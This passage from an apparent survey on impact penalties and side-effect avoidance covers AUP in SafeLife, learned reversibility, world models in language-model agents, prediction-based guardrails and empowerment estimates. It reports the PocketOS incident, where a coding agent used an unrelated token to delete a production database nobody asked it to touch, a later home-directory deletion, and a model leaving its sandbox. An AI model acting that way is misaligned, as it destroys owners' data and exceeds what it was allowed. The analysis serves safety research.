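The agent may also fail to represent rare accidents. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be up to 0.07 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, and up to 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.01. An estimate of zero is within the second limit, so the agent might have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn transition probabilities.

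*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension still requires that every state can be reached from every other and that the goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. For example, a robot whose camera never shows the vase could achieve every goal about its camera images without representing the vase.

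Finally, the theorem shows that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### A separate representation for the penalty

A designer can also train a separate network for the penalty, so that the penalty does not depend on what the task network has learned. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) did this using attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and described side effects as a large and unsolved problem.

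The agent earned points by building grey patterns or removing red ones, and its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns around it. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the world had evolved without interference. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to this score, which the agent did not receive.

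The AUP agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. An encoder learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Another network then learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. Finally, the agent learned its task with the AUP penalty, calculated from those Q-values. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty, using the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

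| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents when they had to remove red cells and when there were more green cells, but they earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward. The penalty also counted changes that the agent had not caused, which is again the weakness of the starting-state baseline.

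Surprisingly, this auxiliary reward protected green cells even though a single number cannot record every one. The researchers suspect that, as in the gridworlds, the attainable utilities of different goals tend to fall together. The encoder still seemed to matter. When they replaced it with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of each image's pixels, the agent avoided about half of PPO's side effects in the task with yellow cells but few in the others.

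The method was sensitive to its settings. In separate trials on the easiest building task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many. Side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels, and using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results that the researchers could not explain. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on.

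*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running. The method has formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but a designer still has to find scoring functions that respond to the relevant damage.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Another approach is to train a network to predict which changes are hard to undo from the order in which states occur. If recordings often show an intact vase followed by a broken one, but never the reverse, the network can learn that breaking the vase is probably irreversible. This does not require first learning a full model of the environment.

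Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function *h* that gives each state a number. Training makes *h* rise as much as possible, on average, from one state to the next, while a further term keeps the numbers from growing without limit. States that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, therefore get higher numbers. If a change is equally likely in both directions, *h* stays the same. The agent's reward becomes

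*r* − β · max(*h*(*sₜ*) − *h*(*sₜ₋₁*), 0)

Rahaman and colleagues report that breaking a hundred vases raises *h* about a hundred times as much as breaking one. The penalty for each additional broken vase therefore does not shrink, whereas under relative reachability it does.

The result depends on who produced the recordings. If they show a craftsman who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending pottery, broken vases come before whole ones and *h* points the wrong way. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use an agent that acts at random, which is unlikely to mend a vase. But a random agent may not explore a complex environment well enough to break a vase. The method also needs an environment in which some changes happen mostly in one direction. It learns nothing from a billiard ball on a frictionless table, because the ball's movements look equally plausible in reverse.

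The penalty also depends on what the state contains. If the state includes a clock, *h* can rise at every step just by following the clock, so the agent may be penalised for any action, including waiting. The formula also has no baseline, so it would encourage the agent to interfere in the sushi restaurant, where eaten sushi always comes after whole sushi.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to estimate reversibility. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the classifier uses pairs of states from a limited time window to predict whether a move from one state to the other is more likely than the reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that a short window misses changes the agent can reverse only by a long route, and that a single threshold for rejecting actions works badly across different situations. Its method instead updates an estimate of reversibility as the agent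 acts, and combines this with a mechanism for rolling back actions.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) adds a reachability predictor to a learned world model. It predicts whether an agent could get from one state to another within a given number of steps. Training the predictor on recorded sequences also shapes the encoder, making it more likely to preserve differences between states that affect reachability. A designer might use the predictor to approximate relative reachability in environments too large for exact calculation, but the recordings would need to include the kinds of damage the penalty is supposed to prevent.

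## What language-model agents represent

A language-model agent works from its transcript, an explicit, ordered record of its instructions, the user's request, and everything it has done and observed so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that builds each prompt, calls the tools and manages state. The model does not remember earlier steps by itself, so the harness gives it the transcript again at every step.

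The transcript records past events, so it can show that an owner agreed to a deletion before the agent carried it out, which the files alone cannot. But the agent has to infer the current state from these events. Suppose it lists a folder and finds *a.txt* and *b.txt*, then renames *a.txt* to *c.txt* and deletes *b.txt*. The folder now holds only *c.txt*, but no line of the transcript says so. If a colleague has since added a file, the transcript does not show it.

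Treating the transcript as the state would not solve this problem. Every action lengthens the transcript, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, and a reachability penalty would count every action as irreversible.

### The hidden state

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives a formal version. At step *t* the environment has a true state *sₜ*, which the agent does not see. The agent has only the history

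*hₜ* = (*o₀*, *a₀*, *o₁*, …, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. When the agent takes action *aₜ*, the environment produces a new state and a new observation together:

(*sₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₁*) ~ P(· | *sₜ*, *aₜ*)

A language world model is a language model that tries to predict the observation. It works from the history, the action and a description *d* of the environment:

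*ôₜ₊₁* ~ *p*(· | *d*, *hₜ*, *aₜ*)

The model predicts the text that the tool will return, which may reveal little about the new state. Many systems return nothing when an agent deletes a file, so a model can correctly predict the empty output without representing what the deletion removed.

This is the same gap as with MuZero and the vase. If a delete command returns "success" for both a scratch copy and the only copy of a customer database, a penalty on differences between predicted outputs would be the same for both deletions, unless the model also had to predict a later output that depends on the database, such as a list of customers.

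How much the transcript misses depends on the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) contrasts web search, where the conversation contains the state, with terminals and operating systems, which have a separate state that changes with each action. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) points out that a company's workspace may contain millions of files, along with service configurations and logs. No prompt can hold all of this, so world models usually work from a selection or a summary, which may omit the facts that determine what an action does.

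The transcript can also become too long to fit in the prompt, so the harness has to cut or summarise it. A summary such as "The agent deleted the old drafts" doesn't record whether the owner agreed, and once the original text is gone, the agent can no longer tell whether the owner did.

A transcript contains the agent's own claims as well as its observations. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it "task-state contamination" when an unsupported claim stays in the transcript and distorts later decisions. For instance, an agent may assume that code works without running it, and then build on it.

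### What models encode

An agent needs more than the transcript to keep its side effects small. It could encode the hidden state of its environment in its activations, predict an action's effects when asked, and use such predictions before it acts. These abilities are separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The clearest evidence of encoding comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a linear probe can recover the whole board from the model's activations with more than 99% accuracy. The paper also cites work that found linear representations of geographical position and calendar time in Llama-2, a general language model.

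In Othello, however, the moves determine the board exactly, whereas an agent's tool calls do not determine the contents of a database. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes current agents as relying on partly unreliable general knowledge in the model's weights, descriptions of the tools in ordinary language, and whatever the tools return. An agent can easily miss an effect that appears in none of these.

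### Predicting effects when asked

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested whether language models can predict such effects. They built a simulated company on the business platform ServiceNow, with over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows (procedures that run automatically when certain changes occur).

In one example, an agent assigns two more pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for them. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a hidden workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. Another workflow then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. The agent receives only a message that each call succeeded.

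In one study, models had to predict every database entry that an action would change, including its old and new values. Accuracy was below 30%, and even the strongest models almost never predicted the complete set of changes. They typically named the obvious table and left out the tables that workflows update in the background.

This score is low partly because the marking required an exact match. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to confusion between readable names and the database's internal identifiers, so a model could correctly identify which user an action would affect and still get no credit. The models had also never been shown the hidden rules, and the tool descriptions didn't contain enough information to deduce all of them.

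To separate missing information from poor reasoning, the researchers gave agents a log of every database change after each action. The share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a constraint rose from 2–8% to 14–30%, depending on the model. Missing information was therefore a large part of the problem, but most tasks still failed with the log. In long tasks, models also failed to connect a rule given at the beginning with a violation much later.

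An agent can complete a task without knowing much about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in 30 environments and tested them on 1,967 questions about those environments. Task success was often a poor predictor of how well an agent could answer, and adding current memory mechanisms helped little. One would expect this if the tasks, like the office robot's, depend on only a few features of the environment.

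*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compares language models that act turn by turn with a system in which a language model converts written rules into an executable model once, at the start. The turn-by-turn models could infer the structure of an environment from text, but had trouble keeping their representation of it up to date over many steps. The paper does not present this as an inherent limit of language models.

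The models that Gupta and colleagues tested date from late 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which recorded actions would break a safety rule. Some had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many violations. This is possible because violations are rare. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 90% accurate but detects none of the risky ones. The models also predicted later steps less reliably than the next one.

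### When the prediction is free and exact

An agent might predict badly because its world model is poor, or have good predictions available and not use them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, isolated the second problem by giving agents a perfect simulator. They tested nine models that process both text and images on four kinds of task:

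- crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole;
- finding a location in a three-dimensional scene;
- moving objects with a robot arm;
- pushing boxes in Sokoban.

At each step the agent chose an action and decided whether to carry it out or simulate it. A simulation applied the action to a copy of the environment, so the agent saw exactly what would happen without changing the real one. The result then went into the transcript. In a comparison condition, the agents did not know the simulator existed.

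The table shows the share of episodes in which each model used the simulator at least once, and each model's average success rate with and without access to it.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
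| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and the two that improved gained only one or two points. Judging from the usage rates, each model ran about 684 episodes, so a difference of up to about 5 points could be due to chance, but the larger drops, such as Maverick's, probably are not.

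Qian and colleagues also tested agents that had to simulate before acting. Average performance fell on every task, and by more than when the simulator was optional. Agents that simulated repeatedly tended to fail, often because they kept replanning after each result without making progress. The extra simulations may not have caused the failures, since agents may simulate more on hard levels. Each simulation also counted towards the step limit, which left fewer steps for real moves.

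The models used the simulator even less on a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it in 0.2% of cases. Average accuracy changed by at most one point.

#### The effect of scale

Qian and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models use the simulator less. The GPT models fit this pattern, with GPT-5-mini using it in 61% of agent episodes and GPT-5 in 21%. The other families fit it less well. The smallest Qwen model hardly used the simulator, and Maverick, the larger of the two Llama models, used it more than Scout did.

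A model that can predict the result of an action itself gains nothing from using the simulator, so rare use is not necessarily a fault. On the frozen lake, GPT-5 simulated in 20% of episodes and its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, though with only about 64 episodes the rise could be due to chance. Ideally, an agent would simulate when it is unsure and the action is hard to undo. The study measured task success, so it cannot show whether the simulator would have helped agents avoid side effects.

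#### Predictions about safety

Zhao and colleagues measured safety with four newer models. In one condition, the agent could consult a language model's prediction of an action's consequences. In another, the prediction could block the action and make the agent revise it. The table shows how well the agents followed the safety rules in a set of office-software tasks, scored out of 100.

| Model | No prediction | Prediction available | Prediction can block |
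|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Giving agents access to a prediction had little consistent effect. They consulted it between 25% and 47% of the time and usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was safer in at most 20% of the cases scored. Blocking improved safety for all four models on these tasks, but it used about six times as many tokens, and GLM's task completion fell by eight points. On simulated household chores, blocking clearly increased the number of safe successes only for Gemini.

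The researchers then corrupted the content of the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained, so at least part of the benefit must come from something other than accurate prediction. Perhaps any interruption makes a model reconsider. If so, a prediction could make an agent safer without improving its representation of what its action would do.

### Training agents to predict before they act

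*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* distinguishes agents that consult a separate simulator from agents whose own policy includes the world model. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, take the latter approach, training one language model both to propose a candidate solution and to predict how it will score. After the evaluation, the model's reward for that step is

*rₜ* = (1 − α) · *s*(*xₜ*) + α · (1 − *D*(*ôₜ*, *oₜ*))

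where *s*(*xₜ*) is the candidate's score, *D* is the difference between the predicted and the actual outcome, and α sets how much the prediction counts. Take α = 0.2 as an illustration. A candidate that scores 0.9 with a prediction error of 0.7 earns 0.78, while one that scores 0.8 with an error of 0.05 earns 0.83. The model therefore has a reason to make proposals whose results it understands.

On a molecule-design benchmark, WMLLM found better molecules than six other methods with the same number of evaluations. The outcome it predicts consists of five molecular properties, so the training does not cover side effects. The same kind of reward could in principle train an agent to predict which files or records an action will change, but someone would have to log those changes and include them in *oₜ*.

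Sun and colleagues train a model to judge a proposed action before the agent carries it out. The model labels the action critical, exploratory or noisy, and replaces it if it is noisy, meaning that it is unproductive or breaks a constraint. They chose not to have the model predict what the tools will return, since the agent can get the real output by acting. This method raised average scores on six search and programming benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. The benchmarks measure whether agents find the right answers or produce working code, so an action that advanced the task but did damage elsewhere could still count as progress.

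The method of Li, Inan and colleagues is closer to what an impact penalty needs, although it too has been judged by task success. Before predicting an action's result, a simulator looks up relevant facts in the real environment with read-only tools. Each result can determine what it looks up next. If three successive lookups, each with ten possible results, lead to the relevant fact, the simulator needs at most four reads, whereas a method that must choose all its reads in advance may need hundreds.

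### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software that customers do not use, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command. The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored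 with the volume.

Crane at first had to rely on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

#### What the agent assumed

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It added that it had neither checked whether other environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. If this is right, its model of the world contained a boundary between staging and production that did not limit the command's effects.

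The command contained only an identifier for the volume and did not mention staging or production, so it would have looked much the same whether the volume held test data or the data a whole company depended on. The owner's model of the system was also wrong in an important respect. Crane had created the access token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account, and concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious.

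The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it represented before the deletion. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis, and Live Science noted that AI agents can produce text to appease a user. The transcript already showed the outcome of the deletion when the agent answered, so a model could have inferred the same explanation from that outcome. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the command would be better evidence, though it might also be incomplete.

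#### A wrong model or too little care

An agent may destroy a database because it does not know the database is there, or because it knows but gives the loss too little weight. An impact penalty addresses only the second cause. If the agent expects to delete only a test volume, a penalty calculated from its own predictions would count the loss of that volume and miss the loss of the production database.

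However, a mistaken model does not fully explain why the agent failed to check. Suppose that deleting a test volume has a value of 4, deleting the production database has a value of −1,000, and checking which one it is has a value of −0.1. If *p* is the probability that the volume holds production data, checking first is better whenever 1,000*p* is more than 0.1, or *p* is above 1 in 10,000. An agent that skips the check is therefore extremely confident that the volume holds only test data, gives the database much less weight than its owner does, or never represents the possibility that the volume holds production data, and the deletion alone is not enough to tell which.

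Researchers could separate these explanations by putting an agent in a copy of the situation and telling it that the volume holds production data. If it then leaves the volume alone, the original mistake probably came from its model of the world. If it deletes the volume anyway, better information is not enough to prevent the deletion. Researchers could also tell the agent only that the volume's contents are uncertain, and see whether it checks them.

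Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so deleting the volume would have exceeded its task even if the volume had contained only test data. In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The quoted rule referred to commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent acknowledged that deleting a volume was far worse than the rule's examples.

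Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar confusion in a later case, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard. The delay gives the owner time to reverse a deletion, whether the agent misunderstood the command or disregarded the damage.

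## Doing nothing and doing otherwise when actions are text

An impact penalty for a language-model agent needs the same parts as one for a gridworld agent: a no-op, a prediction of what would happen after it, and a deviation measure. In a gridworld, the designer adds the no-op to a short list of moves and calculates the deviation from known states. A language-model agent can write any text, so the designer has to decide which outputs count as doing nothing and when two outputs count as the same act.

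### Four candidates for the no-op

The agent could stop, refuse to continue, ask the user, or make a read-only tool call, which fetches information without changing anything. These options usually lead to much the same baseline before a task begins, but they may lead to different baselines partway through.

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer accounts to a new database. It copies each account and deletes the original, and the company's website will use the old database until the last account has moved. After 600 accounts, 600 customers cannot log in. If the agent carries on, it finishes within minutes and everyone can log in again. The timings for the alternatives are invented:

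- If the agent stops silently, nobody notices for over an hour.
- If it refuses and explains why, a technician reads the explanation after 20 minutes and moves the accounts back at a rate of ten a minute.
- If it asks whether to continue, the user says yes after 20 minutes and the agent finishes.
- If it makes a read-only call, such as counting the accounts, and repeats it at every step, the accounts stay where they are.

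Let the penalty be the number of customers whose access after an hour differs from the baseline.

| No-op | Customers without access in the baseline | Penalty for finishing | Penalty for stopping silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop silently | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Refuse and explain | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Ask the user | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Repeat a read-only call | 600 | 600 | 0 |

If the no-op is to stop silently, the agent gets the largest penalty for finishing the job and no penalty for abandoning it. This is much like the problem with the car that crashes if it does nothing. Counting only losses removes the penalty for finishing, but the agent still gets no penalty for abandoning the job.

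Asking the user gives the best baseline here only because the user answers quickly and says yes. The agent would have to predict that answer, which may depend on how the question is worded. The result for the read-only call depends on what the agent does next. If it counts the accounts once and then resumes the migration, the number of customers without access in the baseline is 0 instead of 600.

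In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. But they compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, since an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes a similar point about machines that must shut down in sequence, and distinguishes cutting the power immediately from a controlled stop.

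Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not undo the migration either, because doing so generally does not restore outside systems such as databases, mailboxes and payment services (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026). The restored agent might have no record of the 600 accounts it had moved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls on whoever controls the environment to reverse an agent's effects when necessary, as well as halt the agent.

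*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts observing, pausing, cancelling pending operations and asking for confirmation as equally safe responses to an interruption. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent obeys, but in the migration these responses could leave different numbers of customers without access.

#### A robot holding a bottle

Experiments with robots show how much damage stopping the wrong way can do. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In simulation, one model began a prohibited task, such as placing a bottle on a rack, and a second model, trained not to do that task, took over partway through.

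Several of the retrained models often finished the task anyway. Others left it unfinished but dropped what they were holding. One training method cut the completion rate from 99.7% to 11.7%, but physical incidents such as drops rose from 12.1% to 27.5%. A score based only on completion would not have shown this rise, because the task is left unfinished whether the robot drops the bottle or keeps holding it.

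Liu and colleagues then trained a model to hold still by keeping the arm motionless and the gripper command unchanged, so that a closed gripper stayed closed. This model completed 1.3% of the prohibited tasks, with no recorded incidents. The researchers used the method only for tasks where they had already checked that a scripted hold worked, so they still had to test the no-op on each task.

### Same act, different words

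If a rollout continues with the agent's own policy, the designer also has to predict what the agent would have written later. Text is an awkward unit for this prediction because two outputs can share hardly any words and still have the same effect, such as two different commands that delete the same file. A small change in wording can also greatly change what the text does. The database command *DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7* removes one customer, but without the *WHERE* clause it removes them all.

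#### Replaying the sampler

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that picks

token = argmax over *t* of (log *pₜ* + *Uₜ*)

Here *pₜ* is the probability of token *t*, and *Uₜ* is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the sampler pick each token with exactly its probability. The method stores the state of the random number generator, changes an earlier token, and regenerates the rest of the text with the same random numbers. This gives a strict counterfactual for the model's output, which isn't possible for a real office because nobody can replay physical randomness such as the wind.

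Suppose the model gave "keep" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4, and the sampler picked "keep". With the altered text, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. A fresh sample would be "delete" 70% of the time. Reusing the original random numbers would give "delete" only 50% of the time, because half (0.3/0.6) of the random numbers that originally produced "keep" would still produce it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model's output gave blue as its favourite colour and described it as the colour of the sea. The researchers changed "blue" to "purple" and had the model generate the rest again. The new text described purple as the colour of lavender when they reused the original random numbers for sampling, but was a thank-you to the user for asking when they drew new ones. Across 4,000 altered outputs from two models, reusing the random numbers kept the wording closer to the original than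 drawing new ones did.

Similar wording does not guarantee a similar meaning. When Chatzi and colleagues changed only the name of a ship's captain in a story, the counterfactual version began like the original, but the captain ended up reunited with a lost love instead of alone and full of regret.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of sampler to study changes to the model itself. They infer which random numbers could have produced the observed text instead of storing them. They stress that different samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactuals, as the two populations of lawns did. A developer can remove this uncertainty by building a particular sampler into the agent, but another sampler would work equally well and might give a different baseline.

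#### Replaying the meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that token-level methods always make the observed token more likely in the counterfactual, even if its meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. A token-level method makes option 2 more likely there, even though the agent chose cautiously in the woods.

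Their method adds a variable *Y* for the meaning of an action in its context, in this case cautious or courageous. It has three steps:

1. From the observed meaning, infer the random factors behind *Y*, without inferring anything about the individual tokens.
2. Use those factors to predict the meaning *y′* of the agent's action in the new situation *s′*.
3. Convert that meaning back into an action *a′*, using

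P(*a′* | *y′*, *s′*) = P(*y′* | *s′*, *a′*) · P(*a′* | *s′*) / P(*y′* | *s′*)

and average over the possible meanings from step 2.

Suppose the agent would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where options 1 and 3 are cautious and option 2 is courageous. If step 2 gives a 90% chance of caution, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The method raises the probability of both cautious options and keeps their ratio the same. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it may need many samples from the model.

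Pona and colleagues illustrated the method on scenes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures labelled for harmful behaviour, and measured its performance on two writing tasks. In one, they altered a model's activations to make biographies of men resemble biographies of women, and treated the person's profession as the meaning to preserve. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and tried to preserve the emotion. They also ran versions in which a language model found the categories by grouping the texts.

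The change rate is how often the most likely meaning differs from the original one, so lower is better. The increase rate is how often the method makes the original meaning more likely than it would be in fresh samples. The third metric, in the last column, is how often the abstract method's repeated outputs resembled each other more closely than the token-level method's did.

| Task and model | Categories | Change rate, abstract / token-level | Increase rate, abstract / token-level | Abstract outputs more alike |
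|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | professions | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% | 78% |
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | found by a model | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% | 81% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | emotions | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% | 76% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | emotions | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% | 72% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | found by a model | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% | 82% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | found by a model | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% | 80% |

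The first two metrics favour the abstract method by design, because they measure whether outputs preserve the variable the method uses to choose them. The models are also small and old, and neither writing task involves an agent changing anything outside the text.

The method assumes that someone can define a useful *Y*. Pona and colleagues say *Y* has to depend on the action and its context, and its categories should be neither too coarse nor too fine. Choosing those categories is coarse-graining again, applied to acts instead of worlds. If *Y* records only whether the agent deletes something, then deleting a scratch copy and deleting the only copy count as the same act.

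The source of the labels also matters. In the adventure games, an action's label comes from the scene that follows, so it can reflect what the action did. In the writing tasks, a classifier labels the text itself. If an agent deleted a database, such a classifier could judge the deletion only by what the prompt and the command reveal.

Even a perfect method of this kind would supply only part of the baseline that an impact penalty needs, because it predicts what the agent would have done in a different situation but not how the world would have responded.

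### Empowerment from transcripts

A designer could avoid naming categories of acts by measuring how much the agent's actions affect what happens later. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) does this with a method called EELMA. An earlier summary of the project, *EELMA* (2025), presented the method as a way to measure the power of language-model agents, motivated by concern that they might seek power.

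Classical empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could act. Song and colleagues instead measure effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves:

ℰ(π) = E[log₂(P(*s⁺* | *s*, *a*) / P(*s⁺* | *s*))]

Here *s⁺* is a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely, and π is the agent's policy. The fraction compares the probability of *s⁺* when an observer knows the action *a* with its probability when the observer knows only the present state *s*. If an agent picks at random between two doors that lead to different rooms, knowing its choice doubles the probability of the room it enters, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it always picks the left door, its empowerment is 0.

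#### The estimator

EELMA has only text to work from, and the same state can appear in many different wordings. It therefore converts observations and actions into vectors, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar vectors. Two networks, φ and ψ, then learn to give a high score to an observation paired with something that followed it in the same run, and a low score to an observation paired with something from another run. They learn this both with and without knowing the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

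ℰ̂ = E[φ(*o*, *a*) · ψ(*o⁺*) − φ(*o*) · ψ(*o⁺*)]

where *o* is the present observation and *o⁺* a later one. Each score approximates how much more likely the later observation is than usual, on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting them cancels "than usual" and leaves the contribution of the action. The approximation is imperfect, and some estimates come out negative.

#### Findings

In small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions in a gridworld, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counted each wording as a separate state.

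Song and colleagues also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. Models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward on three of the four sites. The exception was the shopping site, where the researchers suspect that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck.

In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, although the estimator was not given the information that logging in mattered. A monitor could use such a jump to detect that an agent has gained access to something.

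#### Why this is not yet an impact measure

Empowerment compares an action with what the agent usually does, not with a no-op. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a database, and later states always show whether it did. Deleting it then scores log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent deletes it in that situation.

| How often the agent deletes the database | Score for deleting it |
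|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 6.6 bits |
| 50% of the time | 1 bit |
| every time | 0 bits |

The damage is the same in every row. An agent that reliably destroys the database gets a score of zero, because an observer learns nothing from seeing it happen. Destroying a scratch file instead would give the same scores, since bits measure how well the action predicts the outcome, not how much anyone cares about it.

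Two of the cases in which empowerment failed to track task success bear on its use as a measure of impact. On WebArena's Reddit tasks, a Qwen model left the test site for external websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment. This is an error in a measure of capability, but a measure of impact arguably should respond to an agent leaving its sandbox. In a customer-service test, small models invented various invalid tool calls, and the different error messages they received raised their scores, although the calls had accomplished nothing. Effects that never appear in a later observation, such as the loss of a database that nobody queries, would not raise the score.

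### Evaluators in place of value functions

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the value functions in the attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty with scores that can come from evaluators such as smaller language models, so the same form of penalty can apply to language-model agents. The penalty then measures the difference between the evaluators' scores for a proposed action and for the no-op.

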